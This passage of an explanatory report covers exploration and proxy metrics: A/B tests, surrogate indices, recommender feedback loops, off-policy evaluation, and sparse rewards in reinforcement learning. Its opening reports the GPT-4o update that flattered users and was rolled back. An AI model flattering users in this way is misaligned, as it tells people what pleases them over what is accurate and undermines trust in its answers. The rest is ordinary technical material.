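The update's automated evaluations also looked good before its release, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good.

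A larger A/B test would probably have confirmed that users liked the update. Testing for flattery and giving more weight to the expert testers would have been more useful. The case is weaker evidence about which part of the training was responsible, because OpenAI combined several changes and didn't report how much each contributed. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article in the Hungarian trade publication PCWPlus, described OpenAI as still working to make ChatGPT disagree with users when they are wrong.

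### How often do early results point the wrong way?

These cases may not be typical. Sigerson and colleagues draw on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought an effect that is positive in a short test rarely turns negative in a long one, or the reverse. They also thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories.

Kohavi and colleagues could not find a Microsoft experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction because users got used to a change. At Perion, Schamroth and colleagues re-examined 123 tests. In 112 of them, a standard analysis after 14 days had picked the version that was better after 60 days. Some of the other 11 tests reversed, and in others the early evidence was too weak to show a winner.

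The workshop's experts thought reversals were more common for changes to content quality, for some pricing tests, and for games that push players too hard to spend money. A publisher that replaces misleading headlines with accurate ones is changing content quality, so a low overall rate of reversals shouldn't reassure it much.

Companies usually stop tests that are clearly losing, and Kohavi and colleagues recommend doing so after a couple of weeks. This saves traffic when most losing ideas really are bad, but the company doesn't learn which of them would have recovered. It can therefore keep believing, wrongly, that early losers never recover, much as a greedy site keeps its low estimate of headline B.

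### What varied experiments can teach about a proxy

Exploration does help here, because the company measures the goal and can revise its proxy. If the publisher tests all four kinds of headline and records finished articles as well as clicks, it can find out where the two measures diverge. Testing more headlines while recording only clicks would not show this. Continuing a few losing tests would similarly show whether some losses are temporary.

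Random assignment matters because clicks and long-term visits can rise together without one causing the other. Keen readers click more and return more often, even if the extra clicks don't bring them back. Sigerson and colleagues report that in a 21-month experiment on audio adverts at Pandora, a music service, estimates from ordinary user data were often biased compared with the randomised results, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

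Even data from randomised tests can exaggerate how well a proxy works. If one group happens to contain more keen readers, both its clicks and its later visits will be high, even when the two versions are identical. Across many tests, these chance differences look like evidence that more clicks lead to more visits. One remedy is to split the users in each test at random into two halves, then compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on later visits in the other. This works because the true effect is present in both halves, while a chance excess of keen readers in one half doesn't affect the results in the other.

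### Predicting the long-term effect

A surrogate index combines several short-term measures into a prediction of a long-term outcome. In the simplest version, described by Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, the prediction is

long-term effect = γ₁ × (effect on measure 1) + γ₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

The effects come from the new experiment. The weights γ come from older data that include both the short-term measures and the eventual outcome.

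Suppose a site estimates from older data that each click leads to 0.2 later visits and each finished article to another 1.5. Per 1,000 visitors, the misleading headline gets 30 more clicks than the vivid one but 18.5 fewer finished articles. The site would predict a change of 0.2 × 30 − 1.5 × 18.5, or about 22 fewer later visits, so it would reject the misleading headline.

For this prediction to be right, three assumptions must hold:

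- The experiment compares similar groups, as random assignment ensures.
- The change affects later visits only through the measures in the index.
- The relationship in the older data also holds for the people in the new experiment.

The second assumption would fail if misleading headlines also put off people who never clicked on them. Neither clicks nor finished articles would record this damage. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) deals with another weakness: unmeasured differences between people, such as how keen they are, can distort the weights.

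Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California that had followed participants for nine years. The programme raised the employment rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters, but the benefit faded, and the nine-year average was 6.4 points. An index based on those six quarters, with weights from three other locations, predicted a nine-year average of 6.1 points. With only the first quarter's data, the index predicted 1.1. So an index can work well, but in this case the researchers needed the nine-year results to know how much early data was enough. They suggest building a library of indices that have already matched long-term results.

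Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tried a similar method at Netflix. They used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. The prediction led to the same statistical conclusion as the full results about 95% of the time. However, most changes had no significant effect, which makes agreement more likely.

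The index picked 65% of the changes that the 63-day results would have favoured, and those results supported 79% of the changes it picked. It never picked a significantly harmful change. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests, while two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. This is a good argument for short tests of ordinary changes. But the study did not measure benefits that arrive after 63 days, and the 35% that the index missed could include improvements that take a few weeks to show.

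### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company with many past experiments can check which short-term measures moved with the long-term goal. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, score each proxy by

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here ρ is the correlation between a change's true effects on the proxy and on the goal. "Signal" is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments, and "noise" is the variance of the random error in a single test.

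The best proxy depends on the size of the test, because noise falls as the test includes more users. Suppose clicks have a ρ of 0.5 and return visits have a ρ of 0.9. In a small test, the noise-to-signal ratio is 1 for clicks and 8 for return visits. Clicks score 0.35 and return visits 0.30, so clicks are the better proxy despite their lower ρ. With ten times as many users, both ratios fall to a tenth of their previous values, and return visits score higher, at 0.67 against 0.48 for clicks.

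Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the method on 307 experiments from a Google recommendation system, where their combined proxies compared well with several alternatives. Netflix also built a new proxy from its own past tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company compared the new proxy with the old one on 123 of those tests before adopting it.

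These methods assume that new experiments resemble old ones, which becomes less likely once teams try to raise the proxy. Suppose past tests show that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could send everyone a notification on day 7. More people would open the app that day, but this wouldn't mean they had formed a habit. Sigerson and colleagues report this example from the workshop, along with a warning that an index from one kind of experiment may be misleading for another.

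The most direct check is a holdout group, a random set of users who don't receive new changes for months or years. Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, describes one at Facebook, which runs thousands of A/B tests every day. Comparing such a group with everyone else can reveal that a company's launches have together made users less active, even if every launch won its own test. The comparison can't show which launches were responsible. Maintaining a holdout also takes a lot of engineering work and denies some users real improvements, so companies tend to save their longest experiments for major changes.

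### A quick biased metric or a slow noisy one

A company that rejected every imperfect proxy would have to wait months for results that might still be too noisy to use. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, Ting and Hung (2025) work out when a quick, biased metric is the better choice.

A/B tests can be modelled as noisy steps up a hill. A product has one adjustable setting, x. The goal is highest when x is 0 and falls by ½rx² as x moves away, where r sets how steep the hill is. Each experiment tests a move of one step in either direction, and the company launches the change if the result is statistically significant. Because some launches are mistakes, x never settles at the peak but keeps moving around it, at an average squared distance V.

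The quick metric has its peak in the wrong place, μ steps away from the true one, but its signal-to-noise ratio is γ times as high. The average long-run losses are:

| Metric | Average loss from the best possible result |
|---|---|
| Slow and unbiased | ½r × V |
| Quick and biased | ½r × (μ² + V/γ) |

The quick metric is therefore better in the long run when μ² is less than V(1 − 1/γ). If V is 100 and γ is 4, it is better when its peak is less than about 8.7 steps from the true one. At five steps, its loss is half that of the slow metric. At ten steps, it does worse than the slow metric, and would only match it even with no noise. Doubling the distance between the peaks quadruples the loss it causes, while doubling V only doubles the loss from noise.

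While a product is far from both peaks, the same changes usually improve both metrics, so the quick one is useful early on. Once the product lies between the peaks, every step that improves the quick metric moves the product further from the goal. Ting and Hung therefore suggest that companies worry more about bias as their products mature. They also conclude that loose launch thresholds, like those that Sudijono and colleagues recommend for Netflix, bring faster gains at first but a worse final result than strict ones. By their formula, a one-sided 40% significance threshold leaves a final loss about twice as large as a 5% threshold does.

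The model is much simpler than a real product. It has only one hill, so the company can't get stuck on a lower one, and the quick metric's peak stays a fixed distance from the true peak. In the headline example, by contrast, searching more widely uncovered a new, worse peak. A company also doesn't know μ in advance, and Ting and Hung leave open how it should choose between metrics. To estimate μ, it would have to run at least some experiments long enough to measure the goal itself.

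## What happens when a recommender learns only from what it has shown?

A recommender system chooses a few items for each user from a catalogue that may contain billions. It usually works in a loop:

1. Predict how likely the user is to click on each item.
2. Show the items with the highest predictions.
3. Add the user's responses to the training data, retrain the model, and return to step 1.

A recommender rarely shows items that it predicts will do poorly, so it gathers little data that could correct those predictions. It gathers more data on popular items with every cycle, and its predictions about them become more certain. Millions of items are therefore in the same position as headline B under greedy choice.

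Unlike the headline site, which estimates each headline separately, a recommender predicts from features such as topic, so it can score a video that nobody has watched. But an item's past popularity is often one of those features. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ranking models at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, tended to predict too little engagement for new posts and too much for old ones. One reason was that the models relied heavily on each post's engagement history. A post with no saves because nobody has seen it can then look much like a post that people saw and ignored.

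The loop can also hide differences between users. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives the example of two people who both like drama films. A recommender that learns from its own recommendations ends up wrongly inferring that they have the same tastes. One that recommends at random avoids this mistake because it also collects their reactions to other films.

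### Simulated loops

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. When a recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity expected under a perfect recommender. When recommenders were retrained at every step, all except a random one made users' choices more alike than the perfect one did, and users gained nothing from the extra similarity. Users whose choices converged most also tended to benefit least from the recommendations.

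*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) criticises how this study measured similarity between users. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with whoever the algorithm currently rated as most similar, so the pairs changed with each retraining. Pairing users by their true preferences, which stay fixed, gave very different results. But Chaney and colleagues had also compared users paired at random, and every recommender except the random one still made them more alike. The disputed pairing method therefore can't explain the whole finding.

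Recommendations may also change what people like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item shifts each time the item appears, by an amount and direction that depend on whether the user clicks. The system chose five items at a time from 100. Even a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, and so had nothing to learn by exploring, soon narrowed its choices to the five items whose appearances most strengthened the user's interest in them.

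Exploration did not reliably reduce narrowing in this model. UCB and Thompson sampling narrowed more slowly than the fully informed recommender, but adding a little random noise to that recommender made it narrow faster, because the noise led it to items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Even purely random recommendations only slowed the drift while the catalogue stayed the same. Random choice, UCB and Thompson sampling could stop or nearly stop it if enough new items kept arriving. These results depend on an assumption about how interests change, which Jiang and colleagues did not test on real people.

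More recent simulations give less uniform results. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used real Amazon purchases and listening records from the music service Last.fm to simulate eight recommenders over two years, retraining them monthly. On Amazon, purchases generally became more concentrated as users followed recommendations more often. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration and is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few take nearly all sales. With one recommender, it was 0.71 if users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 if they always followed them. Another recommender, which suggests items similar to past purchases, also sent buyers to niche products. On Last.fm, concentration changed much less.

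Each simulated user's consumption also became less varied over time, no matter how often users followed the recommendations. This happened even when they never followed them, so the recommender can't be the whole explanation. When users chose without recommendations, they drew 80% of the items they considered from overall bestsellers and their own past favourites, which would narrow their choices anyway.

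### Why old logs cannot evaluate an unseen item

A company that suspects its recommender of neglecting good items might look for evidence in its logs. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the standard method, inverse propensity weighting:

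estimated value = (1/N) × Σ (π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)) × reward

The sum runs over the N logged recommendations. For each one, π_new(a|x) and π_old(a|x) are the probabilities that the new and old policies show item a in context x. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to show an item, each logged click on it counts three times.

Suppose a site has three videos:

| Video | True click rate | Share under old policy | Share under new policy |
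|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 20% |
| B | 6% | 10% | 30% |
| C | 9% | 0% | 50% |

The old policy gets clicks 5.1% of the time, and the new one would get them 7.3% of the time. But the logs contain no showings of C, so the estimate for the new policy treats C as a video that nobody clicks. As the log grows, the estimate approaches 0.2 × 5% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.8% and the site becomes more confident in it, so the site would reject the new policy even though it is better.

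The overlap condition, also called common support, fails here. It requires the old policy to have had some chance of showing every item that the new policy might show. Without overlap, the method underrates a new policy that shows good unseen items, and the error grows as the policy gives those items more traffic. The method therefore favours policies that resemble the old one.

Overlap often fails. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that the highest bidder in an advertising auction always wins, so the losing adverts have no chance of being seen and standard weighting cannot evaluate them. If a site always lists three videos in the same order, its logs contain only one of the six possible orders, and *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) counts the other five as failures of overlap. Analysts can drop the unsupported cases or change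 the weights, but *DOLCE* (2025) notes that this typically changes the population they are estimating for. The resulting estimate is of little use to a company that wants to know about the unseen items.

Showing videos at random to a small share of visitors restores overlap. If the site shows C to a random 1% of a million visitors, the weighted estimate of C's click rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, easily small enough to see that C beats A. But if 100 unseen videos share that 1%, each gets about 100 showings, and the standard error rises to 3 points. If the site chose uniformly from a catalogue of millions, it would learn almost nothing about any one video.

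Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform random choice gives the best protection against the worst case when nothing is known about the rewards or the policy to be evaluated, but it requires a lot of data. In their simulation with 10,000 items, the policy to be evaluated chose among the ten best. Observing the ten items with the highest estimated rewards 1,000 times in total gave as accurate an evaluation as 100,000 observations spread over the whole catalogue. This works only if the estimates are roughly right. If an excellent item had a badly low estimate, it would fall outside the ten, and the logs would again contain nothing about it.

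### An A/B test that splits the videos too

Instead of studying logs, researchers can let some users try a system that explores, but an ordinary A/B test tends to show no benefit, or a loss. Users in the exploring group see more videos of uncertain quality. When one of these videos turns out to be good, the recommender also starts showing it to the control group, because both groups share a catalogue. The control group therefore benefits from the discovery without having seen the extra uncertain videos.

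Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. They randomly assigned 5% of users and 5% of videos to each group, keeping all of a creator's videos in the same group. Users could see only their own group's videos, so a video's success in one group could not affect the other.

The percentage of users in the test has to match the percentage of videos. Suppose full deployment would give 10,000 new videos 100 exploratory showings each. A test on 5% of users provides only 50,000 showings. If the test covers all 10,000 videos, each gets five, which is too few to change much. If it covers 5% of the videos, each gets 100, as it would after a full launch.

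The control group used the existing greedy system. In the other group, the platform reserved some slots for new videos and for older ones with few positive interactions. A video lost its right to those slots once it had passed a set number of positive interactions, and Su and colleagues counted only what it earned afterwards. The reserved slots could therefore start a video off but could not inflate its score:

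| Positive interactions after leaving the reserved slots | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The greedy system had been missing major hits as well as obscure videos. The distribution of successes above 10,000 interactions had almost the same shape in both groups, so the extra videos were not concentrated near the bottom of that range. The gap in early successes also widened during the test. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the exploring group producing more videos that found an audience.

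### Does a larger catalogue keep users coming back?

Having a larger number of successful videos does not necessarily make users happier. People have limited time, and much of the attention the new successes received probably came from other videos. Su and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which they shrank the catalogue.

For four weeks, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in one group. The hidden part differed between users but stayed the same for each user. The system retrieved extra candidates so that the ranking model still had as many videos to choose from. The researchers measured the number of satisfied daily users, meaning people who had at least one interaction that a model based on satisfaction surveys predicted they would like. This number fell roughly in proportion to the reduction in discoverable videos, and the loss grew over the four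 weeks.

Su and colleagues conclude that exploration enlarges the catalogue and that a larger catalogue satisfies users in the long run. To connect the two results, they have to assume that adding videos helps about as much as removing them hurts. They removed videos at random, so users lost established favourites along with obscure videos, whereas exploration adds mostly new and rarely seen ones. The similar distribution of successes makes the assumption more plausible. But users may notice at once when a favourite disappears, while another million videos may make little difference on a platform that already has billions. Su and colleagues warn that the benefit may grow linearly only within a certain range and then level off.

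They also found that exploration helps by giving the model more varied training data, a benefit that does not depend on this assumption. An ordinary test hides this benefit because both groups' models learn from the same logs. Su and colleagues kept the logs separate, training one model on data from a greedy system and another on data from an exploring one. They then ran both models greedily on new traffic, so that only the training data differed. The model trained on exploratory data satisfied users more, and its lead was still growing after three months.

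### What one reserved slot costs

An earlier Google study gives a price for reserving space. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, set aside a single slot for new and rarely seen items on a large platform. For each request:

1. A model that predicts from the items' content nominates 50 candidates.
2. A filter removes those that have already had enough interactions to compete in the ordinary slots.
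3. Thompson sampling on clicks followed by at least ten seconds of use picks ten of the rest.
4. The platform's main ranking model chooses one to show.

In a one-month test that split users and items together, 4% to 7.2% more items reached various thresholds for daily showings. Creators uploaded more, and this effect was still growing at the end of the month. Total time on the platform fell by 0.12%, while time spent on small creators' items rose by 5.5%. The 0.12% loss is small in percentage terms but amounts to a lot of viewing on a platform with billions of users, and the test was too short to show whether a better catalogue would make up for it.

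The feedback loop can start again inside the reserved slot. Wang and colleagues replaced the content-based model with one that retrained continually on the latest 15 minutes of interactions. The new model matched people with items they liked more, but 1.79% fewer items reached 1,000 showings a day, and time spent on small creators' items fell by 1.41%. When both models nominated candidates for the same request, items with some early success took over the slot. The team solved this by picking one model at random for each request, with the content-based model handling 80% of requests.

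Two later papers from Google describe ways to waste fewer exploratory showings. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, point out that giving every new item an equal share of traffic wastes some of it on items that would succeed anyway and on others that never will. Their system predicts how much traffic each item needs before the main recommender will start recommending it. Items with poor prospects still get some traffic, in case the prediction is wrong. Google put the system into use, but the paper reports no figures for its effect on users.

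A new video can also start badly if the first people to see it are unlikely to enjoy it. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that doesn't show a video to a user whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average. If 20 of a video's first 100 viewers were satisfied, its average is 20% with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the system would not show it to users with a predicted satisfaction below about 12%. In a live test that split users and videos, this rule cut exploratory showings by 20%, yet the number of videos the main system could recommend rose by 10%.

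### Adding uncertainty to a neural network

When a platform explores only in reserved slots, the greedy system still fills the rest. Su and colleagues also built exploration into the ranking model itself, using the neural linear bandit, a form of Thompson sampling.

Their network predicts whether a user will finish a video. Its last layer turns each pair of user and video into a list of 128 numbers, φ, and the prediction is a weighted sum φᵀβ. An ordinary model uses one best estimate of the weights β. The neural linear bandit treats these weights as uncertain and applies Bayesian linear regression to them, while the rest of the network works as before. The variance of a prediction is then

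σ² φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ = εI + the sum of φφᵀ over past showings

Here σ² sets the amount of exploration, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tiny constant that stabilises the calculation. The variance is large when few past showings had a similar φ. For each candidate video, the system does the following:

1. Take the network's usual score, expressed as log-odds.
2. Calculate the variance from the formula.
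3. Draw a random score from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
4. Convert the draw to a probability, and rank the videos by the result.

Suppose φ has only two numbers, one for cooking videos and one for welding videos, and the system has shown 10,000 cooking videos and 100 welding videos. With σ² at 10, the value Su and colleagues used, the standard deviation is √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.03 for cooking and √(10/100) ≈ 0.32 for welding. If the network gives a cooking video log-odds of 0.2 (a 55% chance that the user finishes it) and a welding video log-odds of 0 (50%), a greedy system always ranks the cooking video higher. With random draws, the welding video ranks higher about 26% of the time. After 10,000 welding showings, it would almost never rank higher.

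The method measures how unfamiliar a video's features are, which only indirectly reflects how rarely people have seen that video. In this example, a brand-new cooking video would get almost no extra exploration. In the real system, newer and less popular videos tended to have higher uncertainty, but the correlations were modest (−0.35 with age and −0.26 with popularity).

Su and colleagues ran the bandit for six weeks on 0.3% of traffic, with a control group of the same size. Positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how new the videos were, and the number of satisfied daily users rose too. Both groups shared one catalogue, so the gain in satisfied users cannot have come from a larger one. Su and colleagues suggest that users of this platform like fresh videos and that people found new interests, since the number of topics they responded well to rose by 1.25%.

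In another test that split users and videos, the bandit raised the number of videos passing 100 later interactions within seven days by 5.3%, and the number passing 1,000 by 5.7%. The reserved slots had raised these numbers by 119% and 59%. The bandit only reorders the hundreds of candidates that earlier stages pick, so it cannot help a video that those stages leave out.

### New posts at Pinterest

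Gudmundsson and colleagues considered splitting users and items into matching groups at Pinterest but decided against it. The company recommends images, videos and products on several parts of its site, and dividing all of them would take too many resources. Users in such a test also see only a fraction of the catalogue, which worsens their experience and makes it hard to predict how they would respond to the full catalogue.

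Pinterest instead keeps a long-term group of users who see only posts created before the experiment began. Everyone else also sees new posts, but Pinterest randomly removes an equal number of posts from the comparison group's catalogue so that both groups have catalogues of the same size. The test therefore measures whether new posts are worth more than the posts they replace. This reflects what exploration changes more closely than Google's random removal does.

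In 2025, new posts raised the number of successful shopping sessions by 18.5%. The gain across all successful sessions was much smaller, but it was larger than in 2024, by 24% in North America and 49% in other countries. Because Pinterest assigned users at random, these results are good evidence that new posts matter. They are weaker evidence for exploration, since a greedy system would also show some new posts, and the growth since 2024 could partly reflect better posts.

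Tests of individual changes give a better idea of what helped. On the page that recommends related posts, engagement with posts that Pinterest did not yet have enough data on changed as follows:

| Change | Effect on engagement with these posts |
|---|---|
| A separate catalogue of new posts to draw candidates from | +16.9% |
| Better features in the ranking model | +18.5% |
| A bonus for posts with few showings | +3.1% |
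| A neural linear confidence bound instead of that bonus | a further +5.3% |

The better features included descriptions of the image itself. Pinterest also hid parts of the engagement history at random during training to keep the model from relying on it too much. Correcting the predictions in this way did far more than adding a bonus for uncertainty. The figures don't give an exact ranking, because Pinterest launched the changes at different times and each built on the ones before it.

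The simple bonus is α/√(1 + β × showings), where α and β are constants that Pinterest chooses. It depends only on how many times people have seen a post, but Pinterest uses it in an early ranking stage because it is easy to run and understand. Pinterest stops exploring a post once it has enough positive engagement or the upper confidence bound on its engagement rate is too low.

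## What if the reward comes only after a long series of right actions?

A news site knows within seconds whether a visitor has clicked on a headline, but a robot looking for a coffee machine may make hundreds of movements before it gets any sign of success. In reinforcement learning, the robot's situation at each moment is called its state, and each action leads to another state. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. The robot's policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state.

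Suppose an episode has up to 20 steps, each with one right action and one wrong one. A wrong action ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward only if it chooses correctly all 20 times. Choosing at random succeeds about once in a million episodes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Until the first success, every episode gives zero reward, whether the agent went wrong at the first step or the last.

The task is easy for an agent that keeps track of what it has tried. If it repeats the actions that worked and changes only the one that ended the last episode, it needs at most 21 episodes. Optimistic learners such as R-max explore in roughly this way, but they need a separate record for every state. Epsilon-greedy does not explore systematically, and it chooses actions at random until it receives the first reward.

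### Sparse rewards and stepping stones

A reward is sparse if the agent gets little or no signal before it succeeds. The best-known test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a series of underground rooms. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap and jump over a rolling skull without scoring a point along the way. The player loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018).

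Intermediate rewards can make a long task manageable. Suppose the agent in the 20-step task also got a reward after every fifth right action, and could reliably repeat the actions that had earned one. It would find each new reward after about 32 episodes on average and finish the task after about 128 in total.

Craftax, a game with 67 achievements, is a larger example of this. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each, and it never unlocked 53 of the achievements. Yet PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, reached 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion training steps. An agent that has learned to make a wooden pickaxe is much more likely to mine stone by accident, so each achievement makes others easier to reach. The distance between rewards therefore matters more than the total length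 of the task.

### Rewards that lead away from the goal

Adding intermediate rewards can also create a trap. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) gives the example of a household robot that earns more reward the closer it gets to a coffee machine. Suppose the machine is 3 metres ahead, behind a wall, and the only door is 5 metres behind the robot. The robot drives up to the wall and stops 1 metre from the machine. To use the door, it would first have to go back to a point 8 metres from the machine, where it earns less reward.

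This reward is deceptive, and the spot by the wall is a local optimum, as it was for the four-legged robot in the DEVOTE test. Unlike clicks on misleading headlines, the reward is a good measure because it is highest at the coffee machine, but the robot is following it along a route that doesn't lead there.

Montezuma's Revenge has a similar trap. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key opens one door. Opening a door earns points immediately, but the player needs two keys for the doors to the final room. An agent that uses its keys on the first doors it finds scores well early but cannot finish the level.

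### Why a rare action stays rare

PPO is a policy gradient method, which means it changes the policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected reward. In the simplest case there is one state and two actions, and the policy chooses action 1 with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is the parameter. If the actions earn r₁ and r₂, the expected reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂. Its gradient with respect to θ is

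p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

This is positive whenever action 1 is better, so the update always goes in the right direction. But it becomes tiny when p is close to zero. If action 1 earns 1 more than action 2, and each update adds the gradient to θ, the policy recovers as follows:

| Starting probability of the better action | First gradient | Updates needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 14 |
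| 1% | 0.0099 | about 110 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | about 10,000 |

A real agent doesn't know r₁ and r₂, so it has to estimate the gradient from the actions it takes. If it chooses the better action 0.01% of the time, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 choices won't include that action, so they contain no evidence that it is better. The headline site had the same problem with B after an unlucky start.

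With three or more actions, the policy can also move towards the wrong one. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, use actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Each action's parameter changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. The average here is 0.149, so the rates for the two good actions are:

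- best action: 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085
- second-best action: 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376

The second-best action gains more than four times as fast as the best one because the policy already chooses it more often. The policy settles near the second-best action and needs over 7,000 updates to move away, even with exact gradients.

Mei and Osband's remedy gives rare actions more weight when their advantage is positive than when it is negative. In one version, an action with a 1% probability gets 91% of its usual weight if its advantage is 0.5, and 9% if its advantage is −0.5. They prove that the method finds the best policy when each state has its own parameters, but show with a counterexample that it can fail when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In an image-recognition test with a neural network, it still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary method. The proofs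 assume exact advantages, so they don't cover a good action that the agent never samples.

Ordinary policy gradients at least keep sampling every action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves this for a simple setting and shows that some faster methods can lock in. Suppose two actions start at 50% and each choice of an action raises its log-odds by 1. The probability of choosing the worse action first and then repeating it forever is

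1/2 × 1/(1 + e⁻¹) × 1/(1 + e⁻²) × …

or about 30%. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) suggests collecting data with a separate policy that gives every action a reasonable probability. This prevents lock-in when each action earns its own reward. It doesn't solve the 20-step task, because a policy that gives both actions a 50% chance at every step still succeeds only once in a million episodes.

### Paying the agent to find something new

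An exploration bonus gives the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In the simplest version, the agent earns 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, so it gets 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. In the 20-step task, the agent would earn a bonus for each new step it reached, so it could start learning before it got all 20 right.

Exact counts are little use when the agent sees images, so Burda and colleagues use prediction errors instead, in a method called random network distillation (RND):

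1. A fixed neural network with random weights turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the images the agent has seen.
3. The agent's bonus is the second network's squared error on the current image.

One way to encourage exploration uses two neural networks. The first turns each image the agent sees into arbitrary numbers, and the second learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts better for images that resemble its training data, so a large error suggests that the agent has reached somewhere new. The agent receives a bonus that grows with the error. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that received only this bonus, and no reward for points, found more than half of the first level's rooms.

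With both kinds of reward, RND was the first method to beat the average human at the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal data. The mean scores were:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO with no bonus | 2,497 |
| PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting the next image | 400 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison, from 2016 | 3,700 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

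Burda and colleagues found that agents using RND completed the level only occasionally, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh the immediate points for using them. The agents also tended to jump back and forth over the skull once they had collected the rewards they knew how to get. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states stay unfamiliar because they are hard to reach, which would be a serious drawback on a physical robot.

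### When the unfamiliar is only noise

The second agent in the table did much worse than PPO with no bonus. It got its bonus for failing to predict the next image, and some things are impossible to predict. An agent of this kind could spend all its time watching a television showing random static, because its predictions would never improve. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

The test version of Montezuma's Revenge sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random, so an agent standing at the boundary between two rooms can't predict which room it will be in next. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors therefore kept moving between two rooms.

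RND avoids this trap because the random network always gives the same numbers for the same image, so its output is predictable in principle. But constantly changing images can still look new. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a randomly changing number to one room of a maze. PPO with RND spent two to four times as much time in that room as a method that trains an agent to reach a given goal. The noise lowered success modestly, by about 11% for RND and 8% for the other method.

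Another approach is to reward the agent for improving its predictions. Suppose an agent predicts coin tosses and the behaviour of a new door, and starts with a 50% error rate on both. If its error on the door falls to 5%, it gets a bonus, but it gets nothing for the coin tosses because its error there stays at 50%. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses this idea but describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem. Measuring improvement can also require a lot of computation, which is why Burda and colleagues chose a simpler bonus.

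### Returning before exploring

A bonus runs out once the agent has collected it, which can leave good areas unexplored, a problem Ecoffet and colleagues call detachment. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the left one, then wander into the right one and spend a long time there. By then it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the left maze, and it gets no bonus for relearning a route it has already explored.

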